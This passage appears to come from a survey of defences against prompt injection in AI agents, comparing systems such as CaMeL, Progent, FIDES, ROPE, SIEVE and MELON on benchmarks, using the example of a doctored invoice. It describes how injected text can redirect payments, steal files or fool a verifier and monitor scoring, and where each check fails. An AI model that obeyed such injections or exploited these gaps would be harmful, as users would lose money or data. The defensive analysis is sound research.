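During execution, ACE runs each app in its own container with only the permissions and data it needs. Apps can't communicate with each other, and a coordinating program checks that every output has the expected type. When the malicious fare app returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for its competitor, IsolateGPT gave the user the false figure. ACE showed a type error for that app and the correct fare from the other one. This design also offers some protection against attacks that only try to stop an agent from working, if the task has another source for what it needs.

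### How well ACE does

ACE never ran the attacker's app in any of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. This result was almost guaranteed, because every InjecAgent attack needs a tool that the request didn't call for. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, ACE ran the attacker's app in three of 2,000 trials. Each time, ACE had chosen the app because its description fitted the user's task, so Li and colleagues don't count these as attacks.

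Those three cases also point to a limit. ACE stops a malicious app from steering the planner away from a competitor, but a malicious payment app with an ordinary description could still match the invented payment sender. It would then receive the supplier's payment details under a plan that had not been tampered with.

ACE's utility on InjecAgent was 83.6% with GPT-4o and about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen2.5-72B. Utility here measures only whether ACE called the right app, not whether its answer was correct. A set of tool-use tasks from LangChain, a framework for building agents, also checks the outcome. ACE got at least 80% of these right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but two of the three task types consist of typing out a word letter by letter. With GPT-4o, a request cost between $0.01 and $0.55 and took 11 to 20 seconds. The number of comparisons grows with the number of apps, and the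 most expensive task had 26 tools.

A false account number would probably pass ACE's checks. It has the right type, and ACE's clearances mainly concern which apps may see sensitive data, rather than whether an outsider could have written the number.

### When the agent remembers earlier requests

All of this assumes that the agent starts each request with no memory of earlier ones. An agent with memory needs to know what it has stored in order to plan, but if it reads the stored text to find out, any old injection in it reaches the planner. Hiding the memory from the planner would make it useless. SPA, the August 2026 design by Girrens and Wang, shows the planner a description of each stored result but not the result itself.

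After each request, SPA saves every result with its security label and notes on its format and meaning. The planner wrote the notes on meaning when it made the plan, before any tool had run, so the attacker's text could not influence them. If the user asks on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, the planner sees from the notes that a stored result contains invoice details and adds a step to retrieve it. SPA retrieves the value and its original label only when the plan runs.

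SPA calls the planner once per request. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA refuses the request and does not retry, because repeated attempts could teach the planner how to get an unsafe plan accepted. A tool result in the wrong format also ends the request. This is safe, but it lets an attacker who can break the format stop the task.

Each label has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I, which is how far the system trusts the value. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

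C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

Data may move from a source to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data as secret as the source, and the source is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value made from several others takes the strictest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

SPA can check all this before the first tool runs, because its planning language has only six kinds of step and no hidden calculations. CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so it may block a payment after earlier steps have taken effect.

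If the deployer requires high integrity for transfers, SPA rejects the plan to pay the account number on the invoice. This stops case (b), on Monday or on Tuesday, but SPA also rejects the plan when the invoice is legitimate. Taking the account number from the bank's records doesn't help if the amount still comes from the invoice, because one untrusted argument is enough to block the call. Comparing the two account numbers first doesn't help either, because the decision to pay would then depend on the invoice, and SPA applies a condition's low integrity to every step inside it. In practice, the user or a trusted tool would have to supply the amount.

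### What the labels add

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. They also split its 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, so that later requests needed results from earlier ones. The table includes a version of SPA that plans as ACE does, without seeing the installed tools.

| Version of SPA | One request: tasks completed | One request: attack success | Several requests: tasks completed | Several requests: attack success |
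|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the tools, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Sees the tools, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Doesn't see the tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Doesn't see the tools, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Planning first stopped nearly all the attacks. Without label checks, attacks succeeded in four of 949 runs on single requests, all of them on one banking task. Adding the checks stopped those four but lowered utility by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs with the checks ended in a rejection, usually because a plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required a trusted one.

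AgentDojo is the wrong test for the label checks, so these very poor results don't show that the checks aren't worth using. Nearly all of its attacker goals are separate tasks, which a fixed plan already excludes, whereas labels are meant for attacks like case (b). The benchmark therefore measures all of the checks' drawbacks but very little of their benefit. The same is true of CaMeL's policies. A benchmark in which attackers changed payees and amounts could show whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

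The results for memory have a similar weakness. When Girrens and Wang let later planners read the stored values, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but they note that the attack they used is a poor test of delayed injection because it was not designed to take effect on a later request. Even the 0.2% in the table may be too high. It corresponds to two runs, and AgentDojo recorded a success in two travel runs although SPA had rejected the plan.

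Hiding stored values from the planner did little harm to the agent's ability to reuse earlier results. When a request needed a result stored by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

Planning without seeing the tools did much worse in Girrens and Wang's tests than in ACE's own. About three quarters of their runs with hidden tools failed because SPA could not match an invented tool to an installed one. Girrens and Wang used a smaller model and considered at most three candidates for each tool, and AgentDojo's tasks are harder than typing out words, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that hiding tool descriptions is practical only if the matching gets much better or the agent's tasks are simple.

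A plan made in advance also cannot cover the many tasks whose steps nobody can foresee, such as carrying out the requests in an email. Wang and colleagues warn that separating control flow from data flow may severely reduce an agent's utility on complex tasks.

The steps for handling the invoice are easy to foresee, but it is hard to decide when to trust a value from outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the standard remedy, endorsement, in which a rule or a person declares an untrusted value fit for one use. Some form of endorsement is unavoidable because nobody can yet trace which part of a model's input affected its output. The output therefore has to inherit the labels of everything the model read, and after a few steps nearly every value counts as untrusted.

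Digital signatures could help with that decision by letting the agent tell the supplier's real invoices from forgeries. But according to the paper, a signature shows only who sent a document, not that its contents are right. An attacker who had broken into the supplier's billing system could send a signed invoice with a false account number.

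## Which tool calls should be decided by fixed rules or by a person?

A system can also check each tool call just before it runs, while letting the agent choose its steps one at a time. Ordinary software can compare the tool and its arguments with a rule, without using a model to judge the call. The rule can limit which tools and arguments a task may use, or where an argument may come from. If no rule determines whether the call is allowed, the system can ask the user.

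For the doctored invoice, rules of this kind work well against case (a), the theft of private files. The differences between the rules are much clearer in case (b), the changed account number.

### Rules about tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a policy, a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Software checks every call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, the system can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

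A company that pays many invoices could write a rule like this (simplified):

```
allow transfer
  when account is in saved_payees
  otherwise ask the user
```

This rule, like a CaMeL policy based on saved payees, stops a transfer to the attacker's account, but it also stops the first payment to every new supplier. A second condition could cap the amount.

Organisations, developers and users can write permanent rules like this one, and a task's own rules can't override them. But few people would write a new policy for every request, so Progent has a language model do it. Before the agent has read anything untrusted, the model writes the initial policy from the request and the list of tools.

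Some requests don't contain enough information to determine in advance which tools the agent will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes also allowing tools that read email and post to Slack. An injection in one of those emails could get the same model to propose allowing a tool that forwards the inbox to a stranger.

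Progent doesn't rely on the model to tell these two proposals apart. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed new policy. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, it takes effect at once. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects all expansions. An injection that fools the model therefore can't give the agent new permissions without this approval.

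With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agent's utility held up on both benchmarks. These runs automatically accepted every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without any updates reduced the rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, but that share would probably have been higher if the AgentDojo tests had not allowed the agent to use non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start without approval.

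*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and because hostile tool results may lead its update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver detects when a rule has been relaxed, but it can't determine whether the extra calls this allows are harmful, so someone still has to decide that.

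Narrowing a policy isn't always safe either. Suppose the initial policy allows transfers to any account because the user's request doesn't name one. After the agent opens the doctored invoice, the model might sensibly narrow the rule to the account number printed there. The solver would accept this change without a person's approval because the new rule allows fewer calls, but the agent could then transfer money only to the attacker.

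### Rules about where data came from

A rule can check where an account number came from without a list of correct ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels much as CaMeL does. FIDES needs no program written in advance, so the model still chooses each call after seeing the result of the previous one.

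FIDES keeps a label for the model's whole context. If an untrusted email enters the context, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every call that the model then chooses. Two basic rules use these labels:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context. In its strict form, the rule also requires trusted arguments.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data has permission to read it.

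The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the agent can leak.

With only these rules, an agent could do little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore replaces the untrusted parts of a tool result with variables and leaves the trusted parts visible. The model can pass a variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents directly, but that makes its own context untrusted.

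The system can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An agent could use this to check whether an email contains a meeting request and, if it does, have the quarantined model extract the details into a second variable for the calendar tool. An attacker can influence the yes or no answer but can't use it to deliver an instruction. A deployer may reasonably accept this single bit of untrusted influence.

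On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers reached their goals 152 times against an undefended agent, 21 times against FIDES without its rules, and never once the rules were on. AgentDojo had recorded three successes in that last setting, which Costa and colleagues discounted after checking them by hand. The share of tasks completed, with no attack present, was:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
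|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, nothing hidden | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovers part of the lost utility in every area except travel. The travel rules already let many tools run in an untrusted context, and the variables mostly confused the model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. In banking, many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES refuses to schedule a payment or change the user's details, which Costa and colleagues count as the intended behaviour.

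The agent doesn't need to do any such reading to pay the invoice. It can keep the account number in a variable and pass it to the transfer tool, so its context stays trusted. The rules in Costa and colleagues' tests did not check arguments, so an agent using them for this payment would send the money to the attacker. The strict rule would refuse the transfer, but it would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice. FIDES's perfect score is therefore very little evidence of how well it would handle case (b).

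The labels also suited the benchmark unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data has no comparable list of attacks.

FIDES has to assume that everything in the context influenced the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to be more precise in *AgentArmor* by treating the record of a run as if it were a computer program. Their system, built at ByteDance, turns the record into a dependency graph. The nodes are the prompts, the tools, their arguments and results, and any files involved, and an edge means that one node depended on another. A registry adds effects that the record leaves out, such as the new folder created when an agent copies a code repository.

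Each node then gets a confidentiality level and an integrity level, and a node with several sources combines their levels as SPA does. Before a tool runs, software checks the edges and stops the task if low-integrity data would reach a place that requires high integrity. For the invoice, one edge should run from the user's request to the choice of the transfer tool, and another from the invoice to the account number. If the registry requires a high-integrity payee, the software blocks the payment because of the second edge. It would also block payment of a genuine invoice, as the strict version of FIDES would.

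The edges are the weak point, because no ordinary program can work out which text led a model to choose a tool or an argument. AgentArmor has another language model infer this, so its fixed rule depends on the guess of a model that reads the attacker's text. If the invoice led that model to infer that the account number came from the user, the check would pass. FIDES avoids this problem by assuming that any text the model has read may have influenced its choice, but it refuses more legitimate calls as a result.

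In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, AgentArmor cut attack success from 41% to 3% and lowered utility without an attack only from 73% to 72%. Across nine kinds of attack, its false-positive rate was 2% for agents using GPT-4o and 8% for agents using GPT-4o-mini. For one attack on the smaller model, the rate reached 19%. AgentArmor ends the whole task when it detects a violation, which helps explain why agents completed only 48% of their tasks under attack.

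### Rules for one argument at a time

The rules so far are too coarse for the invoice, because they treat a source as trusted or untrusted regardless of what the user asked for. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) instead sets a rule for each sensitive tool argument and adjusts it to the user's request.

The setup happens once. A model lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, together with the arguments that could do harm, and gives each argument a default rule, which people then review. Tools that only read always run. When a request arrives, a second model, called the router, reads it along with trusted facts about the user's account and adjusts the rules where the defaults don't fit. The router never reads what the tools return. These are the main rules:

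| Rule | Values it accepts | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the request or the user's own identity | A new password |
| Sourced | Those, and any from an authenticated source that the request names | The payee of a transfer |
| Record | Those in the request, the user's identity or the user's own protected records | The product in a repeat order |
| Explicit | None, unless the request names the target | Deleting a code repository |
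| Free | Any | The wording of an email |

Let xₚ be the value that the agent proposes for a sensitive argument p, and let Admₜ(p) be the set of values that p's rule accepts at step t. Software allows the call only if

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(p) for every sensitive argument p

For the first three rules, the value must appear whole in one of the trusted texts, so a trusted mention of "notevil.com" doesn't make "evil.com" acceptable. The set can grow as the agent reads more from trusted sources, so nobody has to predict the agent's steps. Because the software ignores untrusted text, an attacker can't get a given value accepted by rewording the injection.

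If the request identifies the supplier, and the mail system verifies that the invoice came from the supplier's address, ROPE can accept an account number in the body of that email. It would refuse a different number in an email from someone else, even if that email had the supplier's name and logo. This improves on the earlier rules because ROPE can accept a genuine account number that the user has never seen while blocking a forged one.

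Many invoices arrive as files or web pages. ROPE treats an unsigned file as untrusted even when the user names it, because anyone might have written part of it. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the transfer even though there was no attack.

ROPE's banking rules also cover the payee but not the amount, so a doctored invoice could still make the agent overpay the right supplier.

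Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with other defences on AgentDyn, where agents have to follow some instructions from outside. The results with GPT-4o-mini were:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Across four models, attacks on ROPE succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and the agents completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence. Progent's result is very different from its performance on AgentDojo, where the request usually contains enough information to write a good policy. However, these measurements come from a competitor of Progent. On AgentDojo, ROPE had no clear advantage over Progent, and attacks on ROPE succeeded 3.7% to 4.6% of the time.

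The results depend heavily on which model is the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, which loosened the default rules far more often, attack success on AgentDyn rose to 5.8%. Ignoring every attempt by the router to loosen a default stopped all the attacks, whichever router they used, but with the three cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks.

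Across both benchmarks, 51 of the non-adaptive attacks still succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of these, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which no check on tool calls can prevent. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient whom the rules accepted. In the other seven, the request let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

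The same kind of delegation explains most of the cases where ROPE blocked legitimate work. ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 tasks that failed with no attack present. In 83 of them, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. An agent could ask the user in such cases instead of giving up.

### Counting the approvals

Many products already require a person's approval for far more calls than they need to. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads files without approval but requires it for other tool calls. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes the usual comparison unfair to rule-based defences. Researchers count the tasks a defended agent completes without human help, then compare that with the count for an undefended agent that would need constant supervision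 to be safe.

They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with no more than k approvals) / (number of tasks)

TCR is the task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes entirely on its own, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary utility figure.

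The Prudentia agent uses the labels and rules of FIDES but gives the planner more information about them. FIDES doesn't give the model its rules, so the model may open an untrusted variable unnecessarily and no longer be allowed to make a payment two steps later. Prudentia shows its planner which tools have restrictions and how trusted the planner's own context is. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

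Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text rather than approve each action. Without that endorsement, an agent may need ten approvals to work through an email containing ten tasks. With it, the user declares the email trustworthy once and the agent then works through the list.

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo, all of which could ask for approval. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

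| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Most of the reduction in approvals came from FIDES's labels and variables, and Prudentia reduced them only a little further. With o4-mini, Prudentia reduced approvals much more, from FIDES's 36.8 to 19.2, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read anything untrusted to decide what to do.

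The numbers measure how often the agent would ask a user for approval, assuming the user approves every legitimate call and stops every injected one. No people took part in these tests, so they did not measure how well real users would make those decisions. The numbers also leave out failed tasks, where a real user would have seen more requests because the agent often kept proposing calls that broke the rules.

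Endorsement makes each of the user's answers matter more. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, a user who skims the email and endorses it also allows that item. Approving the calls one by one is tedious, but it would have shown the unexpected call separately.

### When people approve by habit

The standard objection to asking people for approval, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges, is that people who see too many prompts start to approve everything. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite Stanton and colleagues (2016) and Seidling and colleagues (2011). Both studies predate agents built on language models, so they support the general worry but can't show how often people would approve a payment requested by an injected instruction.

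Shi and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much harm habitual approval could do. On AgentDojo, Progent's attack success rate was 1.0% when the system accepted every expansion of the policy and zero when a reviewer checked them. The difference is small because the initial policy had already stopped most attacks and the model that updates it usually proposed nothing harmful. However, the reviewer was idealised and would never allow unrestricted transfers or accept a malicious address. Habitual approval would matter more in tasks like AgentDyn's, where legitimate work often needs permissions that the request doesn't mention.

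One reply is to require approval only for calls that are hard to reverse. In the invoice task, a system that asks about every call would interrupt the user four times, and one that asks about every change would interrupt twice, for the transfer and the calendar entry. The user can delete a calendar entry but may never get the money back, so only the transfer needs a person's approval. ROPE's explicit rule similarly blocks irreversible actions, such as deleting a repository, unless the request names the target. The agent in Google's Chrome also asks for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

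This is a good default, though it would save less in some jobs than in others. An assistant that mostly sends email would still have to ask often, because nobody can recall a leaked file. Fixed rules can help by approving routine cases, such as a reply to someone the user named.

Showing fewer prompts also doesn't help users who can't judge the ones they still see, such as a request to approve an unfamiliar account number. A better prompt could show that the number came from today's email and differs from the one used for the last payment, which is a good reason to call the supplier. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where data came from and how much the system trusts it, but they warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the prompt displays, and they leave the design to future work.

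OpenAI's 2026 account of designing agents to resist prompt injection describes a narrower check, which applies when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

In case (a), such a check could show the user a list of private files about to be sent to an unknown address, which most people would recognise as wrong. A check for leaked information would not catch a fraudulent payment, because the user asked the agent to send the supplier's account number to the bank. The transfer therefore needs its own rule about the payee.

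## Would the agent have made this tool call without the untrusted text?

A rule about payees or sources works only if someone has decided in advance which ones are acceptable. Some checks avoid this by testing whether the untrusted text influenced the tool call. If an agent emails private files only because a sentence in an invoice led it to, it would not have made the call without reading that sentence.

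A defender can only estimate what the agent would have done without the untrusted text, and there are two ways to do it. One is to have a model write a reference plan from the user's request alone and compare each proposed call with that plan. The other is to rerun the agent at the same step with part of its context removed or reworded, and compare the calls from the two runs. Either way, the agent can still choose its actions one step at a time, and the comparison happens before the call runs.

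### A list of expected calls

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng published in April 2026, begins with a planner that receives only the user's request I and the tool definitions T. Its output is a reference set,

S_ref = P(I, T) = {a₁, a₂, …, aₖ}

where P is the planner and each a is an expected call.

The agent then works normally, and PlanGuard checks whether each call the agent proposes exactly matches the text of an entry in the set. A matching call runs, a call to an unlisted tool fails, and a call to a listed tool with different arguments goes to a model called the verifier.

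The verifier reads the request, the reference set, the proposed call and the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing it. Its main purpose is to allow harmless differences in wording. For example, the planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent "lastweek", and exact matching would treat these as different calls.

For the invoice, the reference set would contain an inbox search, a call to open the message, a transfer and a calendar entry. In case (a), PlanGuard blocks the calls that read and email private files, however persuasive the attacker's text was.

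In case (b), the verifier checks the payment but has no genuine account number to compare with the one in the payment. The agent's reasoning would probably give the invoice as the source of the number, which is true whether or not the invoice is genuine. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit for requests such as paying a bill in an email. They plan to address it by using rules to extract information, but if the attacker has altered the bill, those rules would extract the attacker's number.

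PlanGuard also can't detect when the agent skips steps or runs them in the wrong order, because its reference is a set rather than a sequence. An agent that paid before comparing the account numbers would face the same checks as one that compared them first.

### How PlanGuard did on InjecAgent

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the planner and the verifier:

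| Measure | Direct harm | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 56.90% | 88.67% |
| Attack success, rules alone | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, rules and verifier | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, rules alone | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| False positives, rules and verifier | 0.97% | 3.28% |

The average attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. The paper's abstract gives an overall false-positive rate of 1.49%, but the two rates in the table average about 2.1%.

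The 72.8% is higher than this model's normal rate because Gong and Deng told the agent that it had to carry out any command it found in a tool result. They did this because the model's safety training would otherwise have stopped some attacks before they reached PlanGuard. This is a reasonable way to test PlanGuard on more bad calls, but it exaggerates how much PlanGuard would improve an ordinary agent.

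The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because InjecAgent contains only attacks like case (a), which the rules block automatically. The verifier's only measurable benefit was fewer false alarms. Gong and Deng also designed it to catch changed arguments, but this test can't measure how often it would.

InjecAgent's tasks are also so short that the planner has little to predict. In a longer task, an agent may learn halfway through that it needs a tool the planner didn't predict. PlanGuard would block that tool without running the verifier. Tool filtering depends on the same kind of prediction, which is why it did so badly on AgentDyn. Gong and Deng measured false positives but not the share of tasks completed, so their results don't show whether PlanGuard would do better. In *ActGuard*, Wang and colleagues consider a fixed plan too rigid, so they compare each call with a short list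 of tools that would be plausible at that step.

A more basic weakness is that the verifier reads the agent's reasoning, which the agent wrote after reading the attacker's text. An injection that controls the call may therefore also make the agent write a convincing justification for it. Gong and Deng criticise earlier defences for relying on a compromised model's account of its own intentions, but their verifier uses the same kind of account as evidence.

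Gong and Deng argue that PlanGuard would resist an attacker who knew how it worked, but they didn't test this. An attacker could try to put text aimed at the verifier into one of the call's arguments. They reply that the agent would have to copy this text exactly, and that fields for dates, IDs or currencies would reject it. This is fairly convincing for an account number, but less so for the body of an email or the note on a payment, which can hold almost any text. They also don't address the agent's reasoning, which has no set format.

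They also call it mathematically impossible for an attacker to influence the reference set, but that ignores poisoned tool descriptions.

### SIEVE: choosing which calls to review

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected plan to save effort rather than to limit the agent. If ordinary software can confirm that a call fits the plan, the call runs at once. All other calls get a closer review, including calls to tools that the plan didn't mention.

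Before the agent starts, a model turns the request and the tool definitions into what Liang and colleagues call an Intent Graph. Each node is an expected call, and the edges show which calls must come first. The graph also records where each argument should come from:

| Source of the value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The user stated it | The amount in a request to send $50 |
| Field | A named field in an earlier result | The account field that a billing tool returns |
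| Output | Somewhere in an earlier result | An account number in the text of an email |

When the agent proposes a call, the software looks for a matching node that hasn't run yet and whose earlier steps are complete. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Pass:** exactly one node matches, and every argument has the expected value.
- **Deviation:** no node matches, or an argument conflicts with its expected value.
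- **Unresolved:** several nodes match, or the software can't work out what an argument should be.

Checking calls against the graph catches some changes that PlanGuard's set would miss. If the graph requires the agent to compare account numbers before paying, a payment made before that comparison is a deviation. A second transfer is also a deviation when the graph contains only one.

Deviations and unresolved calls go to a review that combines four scores between 0 and 1:

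S = 0.1 S_relevance + 0.7 S_necessity + 0.1 S_source + 0.1 (1 − S_risk)

Relevance measures how similar the agent's justification is to the user's request. Necessity is a model's judgement of whether the task needs this call. The source score reflects how reliable the action's source is, and the risk score depends only on the tool. SIEVE approves the call if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

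A bank transfer has the maximum risk score of 1, so the last term adds nothing to the total. If the model gives a transfer a necessity score of 0.8, the total can't exceed 0.76, and SIEVE asks the user or blocks the call. SIEVE can allow a transfer without asking the user only if its necessity score is close to 1.

The model's judgement matters far more than the other scores. When Liang and colleagues removed it and reweighted the rest, attack success in one AgentDojo test rose from 0.53% to 4.95%. SIEVE's decisions on difficult calls therefore depend mainly on a model that reads a history that may include the attacker's text.

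On AgentDojo, SIEVE reduced the average attack success rate from 11.99% to 0.34%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 89.69% to 87.63%. Liang and colleagues also tested it on AgentLure, where the agent has to work out the right action from outside text. There are 320 attacks, and the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
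|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100.0% |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT, which updates its rules as the agent works | 6.56% | 82.5% |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% |

These are good results for tasks that rigid plans handle badly, but they depend partly on a simulated user, a model that had seen only the original request and answered SIEVE's confirmation prompts.

Selective review also reduced SIEVE's token use by about 11% compared with a version that reviewed every monitored call, with no loss of utility. Reviews fell from 3.60 to 2.05 per task. The token reduction is modest because the agent's own reasoning and the graph take the same number of tokens in both versions.

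Liang and colleagues then gave another model SIEVE's scoring policy and its record of each original attack, and had the model rewrite each attack once. The attacks' success rate rose to 7.5%. This is a mild test, because the attacker couldn't revise the text again after seeing it fail.

They found that in all 19 successful attacks in the original test, the attacker had entirely replaced the legitimate task content. In one attack, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with an outsider. The agent could no longer read the original action item anywhere, so the review had nothing to compare the false one with.

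Case (a) would be a deviation because the graph for an invoice payment has no step that emails private files, and the review would probably block it. Case (b) resembles the 19 failures. If the account number is in the text of an email, the software can't determine the correct value, and the call goes to a review that can't determine it either.

SIEVE stopped every AgentLure attack that changes arguments, so it can catch some attacks of this type. It has a better chance when the genuine details are still present. Liang and colleagues describe a bill that contains the real account number and an injected request to pay an extra "service fee" to a different account. The review can at least compare the two payments in that case.

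A structured invoice could be more dangerous than an unstructured email. If a tool returns the invoice's account number in a named field, the graph can specify that field as the source of the payee. If the number is false, the payee would still match its expected value, and the payment would pass without review if the other arguments matched too.

### MELON: running the agent without the request

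Running the agent a second time and comparing its tool calls with the first run avoids having to predict the right steps. The obvious test would be to remove the untrusted text and see whether the call disappears. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the user's request and keeps the untrusted text. If the agent still makes the call, the request probably wasn't the reason for it.

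They express this as a statement about probabilities. Let A be the agent's next action, q the user's request, H its earlier actions and O′ the tool results, including an injection. After a successful attack,

P(A | q, H, O′) ≈ P(A | O′)

In an honest run, the action should be much more likely with the request than without it.

At each step, MELON merges all the tool results so far into one text and leaves out the agent's earlier actions. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the text and follow any instructions it contains. The same model then reads this and may propose tool calls. MELON adds these calls to a list without running them, and keeps the list for the rest of the task. If a call from the real run resembles any call on the list, MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

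The list is necessary because the two runs can reach the attacker's task at different times. The real agent may do some of the user's work first, while the second run has no other work and may start on the attacker's task immediately.

To compare two calls, MELON writes each as a short text with the tool's name and its arguments. For an email it includes only the recipients, and for a transfer only the payee and the amount. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two calls c and h, with vectors φ(c) and φ(h), count as the same if

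φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|) > 0.8

An attacker's email still matches if the two runs give it different subject lines. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since the strongest attack's success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four static attacks. The results for GPT-4o include a version that also repeats the user's request after each tool result:

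| Measure | No defence | MELON | MELON, request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 80.41% | 68.04% | 76.29% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 69.08% | 58.78% | 68.72% |
| Attack success, average | 16.06% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| Attack success, strongest attack | 51.03% | 0.95% | 1.27% |

MELON roughly doubles the number of calls to the model. The two runs can happen at the same time, so the delay grows less than the number of calls. Because MELON ends the whole task when it finds a match, it can leave much of the user's work undone. In Liang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, agents with MELON completed 43.76% of their tasks under attack, while agents with SIEVE completed 86.43%.

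MELON also can't detect an attack that doesn't need a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it, and 73% of them succeeded through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the proof concerns a version that combines n second runs, each with a different neutral task. If honest calls have an average similarity score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

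exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is about 0.03%. It assumes that the runs make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. Reaching 0.03% would also take a hundred extra runs at every step, while the version in the table uses one.

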